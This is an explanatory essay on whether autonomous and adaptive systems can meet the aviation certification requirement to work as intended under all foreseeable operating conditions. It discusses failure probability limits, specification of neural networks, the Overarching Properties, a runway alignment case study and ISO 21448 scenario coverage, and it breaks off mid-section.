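# Can autonomous and adaptive systems be certified to work as intended under all foreseeable operating conditions?

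## What the certification clause says and how an ordinary aircraft system meets it

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements, based on evidence submitted before the product enters use. To sell a new type of airliner, a manufacturer must show an aviation authority that the design complies with a long code of airworthiness rules. If the authority agrees, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design rather than any individual aircraft. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

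One rule in that code ("the clause" for short) requires, roughly, that almost all equipment on board work as intended under all foreseeable operating conditions. Engineers have long met this requirement for pumps, altimeters and stall warnings. It is much less clear whether anyone can meet it for a system that chooses its own actions in an open environment, or for one whose behaviour keeps changing after approval. The answer depends largely on exactly what the clause requires.

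Regulators have practical reasons for such a sweeping demand. Passengers cannot inspect a flight computer, no inspector can ride along on every flight, and a design fault repeats in every aircraft of the type, so the authority wants the question settled before the aircraft carries passengers. The University of York's *pyramid of predictability* describes the simplest framework for a regulator in a highly safety-critical field such as nuclear energy as demanding a very high level of safety with absolute certainty, including checks on every change to a system's operation under all conditions. Engineers cannot supply absolute certainty, so in practice the regulator sets a threshold and, at approval, accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures.

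### The wording and its history

"Work as intended under all foreseeable operating conditions" is a paraphrase. It closely matches section 4b.606 of the Civil Air Regulations, an older American code, which required equipment to perform its intended functions "reliably under all reasonably foreseeable operating conditions". The section's text appears in the FAA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2022).

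The rule for airliners and other large aircraft is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). Its November 1964 version, preserved in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations*, omits the earlier words "reliably" and "reasonably" and requires equipment to perform its intended functions "under any foreseeable operating condition". Most engineers know the clause by this wording. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations* shows that the rotorcraft rule of the same month used the same phrase.

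That wording is no longer the law for large aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule published in August 2024, rewrote section 25.1309 with effect from 26 September of that year. The new text drops the word "foreseeable" and says that equipment the rules require, or "whose improper functioning would reduce safety", must "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions".

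The FAA adopted the new paragraph (a) partly to match the European text, so that a manufacturer seeking approval in both the United States and Europe would have a single set of requirements. It also wanted to stop requiring passenger entertainment and similar amenities to perform as intended. Such equipment now only has to be harmless, whether it functions normally or abnormally. Boeing and two trade associations asked the FAA to limit the requirement to equipment necessary for safe operation. The FAA refused because systems whose failure affects safety would then not have been evaluated. In its discussion of paragraph (a), the FAA did not argue that "foreseeable" was too strong or too vague.

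EASA had taken up the joint working group's recommendations on this section much earlier, in the October 2003 first issue of its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. The European paragraph (a)(1) has the same requirement that the equipment it covers perform as intended under the operating and environmental conditions. For the remaining equipment, the European text uses the phrase "not a source of danger in themselves", which the FAA considers generally equivalent in meaning to its own phrase.

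Rules for smaller aircraft have become more explicit about which operating conditions count. The former rule for small airplanes, section 23.1309 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Equipment, systems, and installations*), already contained the 2024 formula. Its successor, 14 CFR 23.2500, ties the intended function to the operating and environmental limits for which the airplane is certificated. Section 22.135 of the Code (*Instruments and equipment*, as revised to August 2026) requires systems to work under all operating conditions "specified in the pilot's operating handbook", so the handbook determines which conditions the rule covers.

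### Performing as intended, and tolerating failure

Paragraph (a) covers equipment in working order, and paragraph (b) covers malfunctions and failures. The 1964 version of (b) required only that designers prevent hazards if something malfunctioned or failed. The present version limits how often a failure may have an effect of a given severity.

The cap applies to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The definition takes account of the phase of flight, adverse conditions and outside events such as bird strikes. The classes below come from the rule and from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the non-binding guidance that accompanies it. Failure conditions with no safety effect have no limit.

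| Severity | Typical effect | Most frequent class allowed | What that class means | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; the crew copes easily | Probable | Expected one or more times in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more workload; possibly injuries | Remote | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but possible several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁵ or less |
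| Hazardous | Large loss of margins; an overloaded crew; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | Possible a few times in the life of the whole fleet | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Extremely improbable" therefore means about one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophic failure condition must also never result from a single failure, however low the calculated probability of that failure. Designers have to assume that any one component can fail on any flight and design the aircraft to survive it.

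The figure of one in a billion has a homely origin. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, at work on the standard for Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling proved onerous. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

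$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

The FAA adopted the approach in its 1982 guidance and has kept the values since, reasoning that aircraft built under them have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the 10⁻⁹ figure as a target for accident rates and applies it only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically. A calculation that reaches 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. Data on component failures are seldom precise, so the FAA will accept a result within a factor of three. Nobody observes a new aircraft type for a billion hours before its approval, so the figure is best taken as a common scale for comparing designs whose parts fail at known rates.

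### A stall warning from requirement to approval

An aircraft stalls when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grows so large that the wing loses much of its lift. In a typical airliner, a small vane on the fuselage measures this angle, and a computer shakes the pilot's control column when the angle exceeds a threshold that depends on the flap setting. The FAA uses this stall warning system to illustrate the limits of section 25.1309. The section covers the system if the manufacturer relies on it to meet the rules on flight characteristics, but it does not cover the way the aircraft stalls, which those rules govern.

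The applicant (the company seeking approval) begins by defining the system, its interfaces and its functions. A stall warning needs only a short definition. It must alert the crew clearly and early enough to prevent an unintended stall, with the flaps and landing gear in any normal position, and it must not activate otherwise. The applicant also specifies the operating conditions, which include the operating envelope in the flight manual, changes to that envelope in abnormal and emergency procedures, and outside influences such as turbulence, lightning, rain and strong radio fields. Conditions inside the aircraft include vibration, leaking fluids, fluctuating electrical power and interference from neighbouring equipment.

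The next step is the functional hazard assessment, a systematic search for ways in which the function can go wrong. The stall warning may fail to come, come too late, come when no stall is near, or stop working without anyone noticing. This list is short, and complex software doesn't necessarily make it longer. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. Its software and interfaces may be complex, but its possible failures reduce to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict. The applicant assigns each failure condition a severity class, which determines how much analysis must follow.

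Next, engineers do a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they start with a component, say the vane's heater, and work out how its failure would affect the system and the aircraft. In a fault tree, they start with the unwanted event and work down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a common mode analysis, they check whether parts assumed to be independent really are. Two vanes and two computers offer little protection if the same ice jams both vanes, or if both computers contain the same mistake.

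A silent failure needs special care because it can remain undetected until a second failure occurs. Suppose that a silent failure of the warning and one further failure elsewhere could together cause a catastrophe. Under the 2024 rule, the applicant must first show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The probability that the silent failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the probability of the catastrophe once it is present must be remote. To use invented figures, if the warning fails silently once in 100,000 flight hours, a check every 100 hours keeps the probability that the failure is present at about $10^{-5} \times 100 = 10^{-3}$. The further failure may then occur no more than about once in a million flight hours, since $10^{-3} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9}$. Where the safety case depends on such a check, the applicant may have to make it a mandatory maintenance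 task, and the authority then relies partly on the operator's maintenance schedule.

This arithmetic does not cover mistakes in the software. The FAA does not count an error in a requirement or in code as a failure, though an error may cause one. Engineers traditionally found errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, which can still be enough for simple equipment. For integrated or complex systems, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Applicants may instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors. For aircraft software the usual standard is DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA. Developers write requirements, trace the code back to them, test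 against them and keep a record of each step. The more severe the effects of a malfunction would be, the more rigour is required. The authority therefore receives largely evidence of disciplined work. Inferring from that evidence that the software will behave well in flight relies on engineering judgement and past success.

Laboratory tests subject the hardware to heat, vibration and electrical disturbance at least as severe as it will meet once installed. Simulator and flight tests show whether the warning comes in time and whether pilots recognise it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so pilots and human-factors specialists judge whether the expected response is reasonable. The complete aircraft may also fly a function and reliability programme. Its purpose, according to *GM 21.A.35(b)(2) Objective and Content of Function and Reliability Testing*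 from the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), is to expose the aircraft to the variety of uses "likely to occur when in routine service", along with some simulated abnormal conditions. The applicant and the authority should agree the details before testing starts.

If the evidence satisfies the authority, it finds that the design complies. This finding depends on the manufacturer building the aircraft to the approved design and the operator flying and maintaining it by the approved procedures. A manufacturer that later modifies the system must determine how the change affects the safety assessment. A short statement that the old assessment still holds is sometimes enough, but a major redesign may need a new plan.

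### The premise, and the claim in symbols

All these steps assume that "correct behavior of a system can be specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation", as Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) put it in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study that NASA and Honeywell carried out for the FAA. The stall warning easily meets this assumption. Its requirements fill about a page, an engineer can work out from the threshold logic what the computer will do with a given reading, and a test pilot can check this in flight.

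The claim that an applicant makes under paragraph (a) then has a simple form:

$$\forall c \in F:\; B(s,c) \in I$$

Here $s$ is the design as approved, and $c$ is an operating condition, a state of the surroundings, the users and the equipment in which the system must function. $F$ is the foreseeable set, which in practice contains the operating conditions that the applicant and the regulator agree must be considered. $B(s,c)$ is the behaviour of the design in condition $c$, and $I$ is the set of intended behaviours. In words, the fixed design behaves as intended in every condition in the foreseeable set.

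Paragraph (b) allows failures but limits their rate. For each failure condition $k$ that the assessors have identified, the probability per flight hour $p_k$ must stay within the limit for its severity, $p_k \le L_k$, with $L_k = 10^{-9}$ for a catastrophe. Paragraph (a), by contrast, makes no allowance for a working system that does the wrong thing under ordinary conditions. But both paragraphs depend on lists that people have drawn up, of operating conditions for (a) and of failure conditions for (b).

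The formula has four parts, each of which can fail separately. Someone must have stated the intention $I$ well enough for an assessor to tell right behaviour from wrong. Someone must have listed $F$. Evidence must support "every", although any test programme samples only some of the conditions. And $s$ must stay fixed, since evidence about one design may be worthless for another. With the stall warning, a failure in any of these parts would be a mistake in the work, such as a sloppy requirement, a forgotten icing condition, a missing test or an unapproved modification. With autonomous and adaptive systems, the cause may be the nature of the system.

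*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision and control, but adds that the boundary is not sharp. In assistance systems, at the lower end, the operator keeps some control or must be ready to take it back. A highly autonomous system can perform all its planned functions without the operator under certain circumstances, for instance within a certain area. A fully autonomous system never needs a human. The paper focuses mainly on full autonomy over safety-critical actions, those whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment.

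An adaptive system changes its behaviour in use through feedback from itself or its surroundings. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast it with a device that looks up new settings in a table as airspeed and temperature change. That device's behaviour also changes in use, but engineers worked out every table entry in advance. The same is true of a stall computer that shifts its threshold with the flaps. An adaptive system measures its own performance against a goal and keeps adjusting its parameters. It can therefore respond to events its designers did not anticipate, and predicting its performance requires knowing its learning history.

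Engineers may train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights derived from data, during development and then fix the weights before approval. The resulting frozen model does not adapt in use. A driverless vehicle that runs on a frozen model is therefore autonomous but not adaptive, while a flight controller that retunes the aircraft's response as the pilot gives all the commands is adaptive but not autonomous. Autonomy mainly affects $I$ and $F$, because the system takes over decisions that a human used to make in situations the human used to interpret. Adaptation bears directly on the assumption that $s$ is fixed.

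### Two readings of "foreseeable"

The strength of the claim depends on the size of $F$. Under a strict reading, $F$ contains everything that could happen, while a bounded reading limits it to what is on an agreed list.

The 1964 wording gives some support to the strict reading. "Any" is a strong word, the drafters had an older text that included "reasonably", and a passenger would probably read the sentence literally. But the same section let manufacturers show that much electrical equipment could give safe service "under foreseeable environmental conditions" by environmental tests, design analysis, or reference to comparable equipment already in service. None of these methods could cover everything that might happen, so the drafters seem to have had a finite set of conditions in mind.

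Current FAA guidance limits the conditions under paragraph (a) to the envelope in the flight manual, including its abnormal and emergency extensions, and to the external conditions an aircraft is "reasonably expected to encounter". The severity to consider is also limited to what certification standards and precedent have established. A gust stronger than the standard gust is therefore excluded, even though it is physically possible. Sabotage does not count as an external event in the safety assessment.

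Similarly, applicants must normally assume that any single part can fail, unless any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that the failure simply would not occur. The FAA allows applicants to treat such a failure as "not foreseeable", but forbids them to use probability calculations to justify that conclusion. Foreseeability in this sense is a judgement that experts share, so its reliability depends on their experience, which is long for metal parts.

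The FAA has sometimes set aside the general method when the possible conditions are too varied to list. For example, it exempts the failure conditions of escape slides and emergency lighting from paragraph (b), because evacuations vary too much for it to define scenarios against which an applicant could show compliance. It considers it acceptable to require particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead, which is a narrower basis for certification.

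The bounded reading also allows for the list being incomplete. The same guidance includes, among its principles of safe design, margins to allow for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". An engineer who makes a bracket stronger than any listed load requires also gets some protection against loads that nobody listed. It is much less obvious how to add a similar margin to a decision.

The strict reading makes the question of certifying autonomous systems too easy, because it would also rule out every aircraft in service. Nobody could show that even a stall warning works in everything that could happen. The harder question, under the bounded reading, is whether an applicant and a regulator can write a list of foreseeable conditions for an autonomous system that they have good reason to trust. For the stall warning, they can rely on its narrow function, a flight envelope with known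 limits and the service record of similar devices. Without these, the quality of the list depends on how well the people writing it can imagine the conditions the system will meet.

Aviation software that doesn't learn had already raised a version of this problem. In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) considered onboard systems meant to detect and counter the precursors of loss-of-control accidents, which are rare and inherently unanticipated. The software has to work correctly in circumstances that nobody foresaw, and it must not introduce malfunctions of its own during the rest of the aircraft's life. Rushby thought such systems were an extreme example of general trends undermining much of the standards-based approach to software assurance in aircraft certification.

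## Writing down what the system is intended to do

The clause requires equipment to work as intended. An assessor cannot inspect an intention, so they work from a written record of it, usually a set of requirements. Engineers verify the system by checking it against that record, and they validate the record by checking it against what people actually want.

Suppose the requirements for a stall warning set the threshold angle two degrees too high. The programmers implement that figure and every test against the requirements passes, but the warning still comes too late to prevent a stall. The system has passed verification but failed validation. If the requirements give the right angle and a programmer mistypes it, verification should find the error.

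The clause needs both checks. Let $R$ be the set of behaviours that satisfy the written requirements, and keep the other symbols from the formula for paragraph (a), where $I$ is the set of intended behaviours. Then

$$\big(\forall c \in F:\; B(s,c) \in R\big)\ \text{ and }\ R \subseteq I \;\Rightarrow\; \forall c \in F:\; B(s,c) \in I$$

Verification supports the statement in brackets, and validation supports $R \subseteq I$, meaning that anything that meets the requirements is something people want. Validation is usually less tidy, because there is no document to compare the requirements with. It also matters a great deal in practice. Holloway (2019) mentions in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* the conventional wisdom that many errors, some would say most, are really errors in the requirements.

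### When examples stand in for the specification

Engineers refine a software requirement such as "give a timely warning" until it is precise enough to determine what the system must do with a given input. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls the result an actionable specification. Testers can also use it to determine what counts as wrong behaviour.

Engineers do not know how to write a specification for perception. A person understands the instruction "detect pedestrians", but a camera produces a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write a rule that states which grids contain a pedestrian. The rule would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and exclude a life-size poster. Developers therefore collect images that people have labelled and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA,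 points out that a developer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs and still have no specification of a hummingbird.

A specification defines what a system should do even with inputs that nobody has tested, whereas a label gives the correct answer for only one image. Testers usually hold some images back from training and count how often the network gets them right. The results support a statistical argument about similar images but don't define how the network should respond to other inputs. The usual measures of thorough testing don't help much either. For the most critical aircraft software, tests must drive every decision in the code to each of its possible outcomes, but a neural network contains few such decisions. Testers can instead choose inputs that activate every neuron, which Goodloe considers easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

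Learned parameters also break the tracing between code and requirements that normally helps developers of aircraft software find missing or extra functionality. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), a paper on vision-based landing, points out that nobody can map the parameters in a network's intermediate layers to requirements. It concludes that certification needs additional standards and means of compliance.

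These difficulties do not affect all machine learning. Some networks replace programs that engineers already know how to write, as in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that recommends horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. Engineers can specify collision avoidance by conventional means and check a network's advice against that specification. Goodloe would concentrate on such applications for now. Developers can also specify some properties of a perception network, and can sometimes prove them for small networks. One such property is that a tiny change in an image must not change the label. But the label can still be wrong, since a network that consistently labels a pedestrian as a lamp post also has this property.

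### The gap between intention and specification

Even if a vehicle's perception were faultless, someone would still need to decide what it should do about what it perceives. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) call the difference between intended and specified functionality the "semantic gap". The gap exists when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit, concrete specification.

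They attribute the difficulty of writing a complete specification partly to the environment, which is too complex and unpredictable for anyone to work through every situation in it. The system is also complex and unpredictable, especially in its interactions with other machines and with operators, users and bystanders. For example, a rule that works for one cautious vehicle could produce a standoff when two such vehicles meet in a narrow street.

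The remaining cause, and the one most closely tied to autonomy, is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. A highway code can advise drivers to adjust their speed to the conditions without giving details, because drivers understand what the advice is for. Burton and McDermid argue that the system lacks this semantic and contextual understanding. The specification therefore has to set out beforehand the interpretation that a driver used to make on the spot.

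Burton and McDermid trace part of the uncertainty to disagreement, including competing objectives, different views of tolerable residual risk, and unresolved questions about what behaviour is ethically or socially acceptable. Collecting more driving data will not settle how long a vehicle should wait behind a cyclist before overtaking. For safety-related tasks in open settings, Burton and McDermid also exclude any system that could adapt its own goals, because someone would have to assure that the goals remained appropriate as they changed.

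Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty comes from the open world in which automated vehicles operate, and would affect a conventionally programmed vehicle too. They want engineers to separate insufficient specification from the particular weaknesses of learned models. The distinction is useful because a defence against one problem may do nothing about the other. A car that fails to see a police officer has a perception problem. If it sees the officer waving it through a red light but nobody has decided what it should do, the specification is incomplete, and replacing the learned model with hand-written code won't help. Many autonomous systems have both problems.

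### The Overarching Properties

Existing aviation standards prescribe detailed development activities, many of which do not fit a component built from data. An alternative grew out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015. Its participants, and the working group that followed, tried to reduce the existing standards to the few properties that justify approving a product. They arrived at three, which Holloway sets out for the group:

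- **Intent:** the written record of the product's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want, including the needs that regulations and the safety assessment impose.
- **Correctness:** the product is correct with respect to that record, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

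Intent roughly matches validation, and Correctness roughly matches verification. Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the group avoided both words because readers tend to ignore a written definition when they already have their own meaning for a term. Innocuity deals with extras, such as unused functions in a component reused from an earlier product.

The statement of Correctness includes the foreseeable operating conditions, and the applicant must keep a record of them. They are the external and internal conditions of use, "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions". The word "known" excludes conditions that developers and regulators don't know about. Holloway warns against dismissing conceivable conditions because they seem extremely improbable, and against demanding every condition anyone can imagine. The group chose not to add a qualifier such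 as "reasonably expected to occur" because past experience suggests that people more often list too few conditions than too many. This is still the bounded reading of the clause, though it favours a longer list.

For learned perception, the approach's weak point is its assumption that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want. An applicant must state this assumption but need not justify it. Holloway defends it by citing aviation's long success in inferring competence from adherence to the rules, and would require applicants to demonstrate it if events contradicted it. The assumption already needs careful handling when a neural network processes camera images, because stakeholders can describe what they want in terms of runways and distances but not in terms of the pixels the network receives.

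Nobody has proved that the three properties are sufficient for approval either. The working group challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still deserves rejection, and by 2019 it had received no examples. The lack of examples is mildly encouraging, but few people had yet tried the properties on a real product. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes them as too abstract to serve as a means of compliance until someone refines them.

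Daw and Holloway regard the abstraction as a strength because it lets the properties cover technology that existing standards do not, and they list case studies as evidence that the approach is practical. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these, a neural-network battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply. Its failures would have only minor effects. Even so, Daw and Holloway report that Intent and Correctness could not be fully demonstrated, because of doubts about how representative the data were. The argument did establish Innocuity. Exposing this gap helps an assessor, but the applicant still lacks the evidence needed to fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness.

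### The runway alignment example

The same research team, mainly from the GE companies, then studied a much more dangerous function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), by Paul, Prince and colleagues, examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the report, but it does not represent FAA policy.

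Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit. Inside each unit, a filter blocks images unlike the training data, and a frozen neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. A flight management computer compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. One version has a human who can override the autopilot, and the other has none. The assessors rate both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, so the system falls under level A, the most demanding level of design assurance.

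The team writes requirements from the top down. At system level, each perception unit must compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing. People can state this intention and check it against the true angle, which a simulator provides. However, the requirement is only an illustration. It gives no permitted error and leaves out the sideways distance.

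At a lower level, to guard against slightly distorted images, the team requires the *training data* to cover all known, non-malicious variations that can affect the output under the foreseeable operating conditions. This requirement applies to the examples from which the network learns because nobody can write the rule for getting from an image to an angle. The intended behavior, which the top-level requirements state explicitly, is therefore only implicit in the training images.

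Paul and colleagues then build one argument for each property. For Intent, engineers must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that nobody uses the network outside its intended scope. They must also show that the development data suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. Correctness requires evidence that the component meets the requirements, including tests on a second dataset that the developers have not used. The team wants the two datasets kept logically separate so developers cannot tune the network to the test.

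Much depends on these premises, as the actual data show. The developers used 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images from a flight simulator, all of one runway seen from one type of small aircraft. The camera sits on the right wing, although the proposed system has two more cameras elsewhere. The developers shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels. They recorded morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions, and the network trained on all four had a loss (a measure of its average squared error) four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. If these images are the lowest level of the specification, they specify the task for only one simulated runway, and poorly at night. The team chose them to test the method and does not claim that they would support a certificate.

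Innocuity causes the most difficulty. An assessor of ordinary software can check whether any part of the code goes beyond the requirements, but nobody can reliably pick out a "part" of a neural network and trace it to a requirement. The team instead asks engineers to identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and to mitigate each one with a requirement on the component or on equipment downstream. It expects the foreseeable operating conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so the network could always receive a new but ordinary input and give a wrong answer that the perception unit itself cannot detect.

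This is why the design has three units. The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Under this requirement, it would not announce a failure if two networks agreed on the same wrong answer, which is a real possibility if they have learned from the same images. Without a pilot to take over, an announcement may only replace incorrect steering with lost steering, and the assessment rates both as catastrophic. The team offers redundancy as a simple illustration and mentions that other solutions exist.

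Paul and colleagues infer from these premises that no part of the component can lead to an unacceptable impact. The inference holds only if the engineers have found every failure condition, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments. They also assume that others will separately verify the image processing before the network and the safeguards after it. Their arguments cover only networks trained before deployment on labelled examples (supervised learning).

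The report sets out what engineers would have to show, but they still have to supply the evidence for a particular product. Its open questions include how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, how to test whether a dataset is representative, how to assign a failure probability to a network, and how to detect a network's failures in operation. Testing whether a dataset is representative was already an obstacle for the battery monitor, where much less was at stake.

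### Pilots and drivers have no complete specification either

Someone could object that a machine that passes a suitable examination should not need a complete specification, since we license people without one. Nobody has written a complete specification of a good driver. An examiner watches a candidate in a few situations, and the candidate may then drive for decades. Pilots face longer and harder tests, but no document lists what they should do in every circumstance or defines a runway in terms of light on the retina.

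The objection is right that societies accept safety-critical work from people whose behaviour nobody has fully specified, so the lack of a specification does not by itself show that a system is unacceptably dangerous. But it does not settle whether passing the same examination is as good evidence about a machine as it is about a person.

For people, the examination is only part of the evidence. Goodloe notes that licences often also require a minimum age, meant to ensure some maturity, and an apprenticeship that may last years. Mentors watch how candidates handle critical and seemingly chaotic situations, and those who cannot cope leave the programme. Researchers do not understand well which life experiences make someone mature enough, or how much a mentor's judgement contributes, so they can hardly write an equivalent test for a machine.

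The examiner also assumes many things that the driving test doesn't check, such as that a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a green coat. Assumptions like this need to be checked for a neural network. In the runway data, a network trained only on afternoon images had a loss about twenty times as high at night as in the afternoon. People also see less well in the dark, but examiners know roughly how human vision deteriorates, and most drivers know to slow down.

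Shared values also fill in much of what instructions to people leave unsaid. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe that moral theories assume an agent with common-sense judgements about good and bad. They cite a thought experiment in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. They conclude that prescriptions of good behaviour are enough for people, but that machines need algorithms that specify every scenario in which an ethical decision could arise. That goes too far for learned systems, which produce an output for any image without anyone having listed the scenarios. Developers can also train much background knowledge into a machine. But an examiner needs evidence that the machine has this knowledge, while they can usually assume that a human candidate does.

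Aviation authorities have been able to certify equipment and license crews separately because the crew deals with much of what the equipment's requirements leave out. An autonomous system takes over that part of the crew's work. Several proposals would license the machine to do that work, and Goodloe thinks the idea is reasonable, but only once researchers have found out what maturity and apprenticeship contribute to a human licence.

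## Listing the foreseeable conditions in an open environment

Engineers who know what a system should do still have to decide in which conditions to check it. In the formula for paragraph (a), those conditions make up the set $F$. The designers of a stall warning can take most of $F$ from the flight manual and the record of similar aircraft. There is no comparable manual for a city street, where a driverless car meets roadworks, parades, loose dogs and drivers who react to the car itself.

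### How engineers build the list

Developers of automated vehicles usually start with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Under ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, these conditions can concern place, time and environment, as well as the vehicle's own speed, computing power and sensors (ISO, 2022). A robotaxi company might specify certain districts of a city, speeds up to 65 km/h and no snow. Nobody then has to show that the car drives well in snow, as long as it never drives in those conditions.

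Within the domain, engineers do a hazard analysis much like the one for the stall warning. For example, they consider what happens if the car brakes too late or for no reason, then work back to circumstances that could cause the error. Accident databases help because they record what has already gone wrong for human drivers.

The engineers collect the results in a scenario catalogue. A typical entry might describe another car cutting in ahead, with a range of gaps and speed differences from which a simulator can draw thousands of cases. ISO notes that developers' use case descriptions typically do not list all the relevant scenarios in detail.

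### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise, even when everything works as built, because the specification was incomplete or the technology was not good enough. The division resembles the one between paragraphs (b) and (a) of the aviation rule.

ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway, although no part has failed. The system's recognition is too inaccurate, and some circumstance, perhaps the angle of the sign on a bend, exposes this weakness. ISO calls such a circumstance a triggering condition.

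The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers confirm by test that the system copes | Developers change the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | Developers search for these scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |

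The road sign scenario belongs in the lower right-hand cell until someone notices the problem. It moves to the upper right when a test driver experiences the false braking, and to the upper left once the engineers have improved the recognition and repeated the test. A scenario may be unknown at first because nobody imagined it, or because nobody realised that a familiar combination of conditions would mislead this particular system.

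ISO requires developers to evaluate the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, but not to list them, which would be impossible by definition. They set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given distance, and a validation target that supports it, such as a long endurance run without hazardous behaviour. Determining how long that run must be is a separate statistical problem. The 2022 edition also added a clause on monitoring vehicles after their release, so developers continue to look for unknown scenarios while customers use the vehicles.

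The applicant shows that the system behaves well in the listed scenarios and estimates how much harm the missing ones will do. This is a more modest claim than that the system will work as intended under all foreseeable operating conditions.

### Why enumeration fails

Suppose that developers describe every road situation by 20 attributes, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the behaviour of the nearest pedestrian. They allow each attribute only five values. The number of combinations is

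$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625$$

or about 95 trillion. If a simulator needs ten seconds for each, a single machine will take about 30 million years. One more attribute with five values multiplies the work by five.

Testers can avoid most of this work if faults depend on only a few attributes at a time. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 in all. Each test covers 190 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Software testers have used such combinatorial methods for years, and ISO lists a report on them in its bibliography. The methods keep the number of tests manageable, but a neural network that interprets images may respond to many attributes at once. The tests also leave out any attribute that nobody thought of.

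Missing attributes matter because unusual events form a long tail. Each kind is very rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are fairly common. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, relays complaints from police in Austin that robotaxis failed to recognise funeral processions. A developer can add funeral processions to the catalogue, but other unusual events will still be missing from it.

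A hypothetical example shows how slowly developers encounter the rare kinds of event in such a tail. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the next event, so that together they account for 1% of all events. After logging 10,000 events, the developers will have seen only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, and the other 905 will still account for about 0.9% of future events. Doubling the log to 20,000 events only reduces this to about 0.8%.

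### Estimating what is missing from the log

Developers can estimate how often they will meet a new kind of condition without knowing how many rare kinds exist. The estimate uses only the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method during their wartime codebreaking work, and Good published it in 1953.

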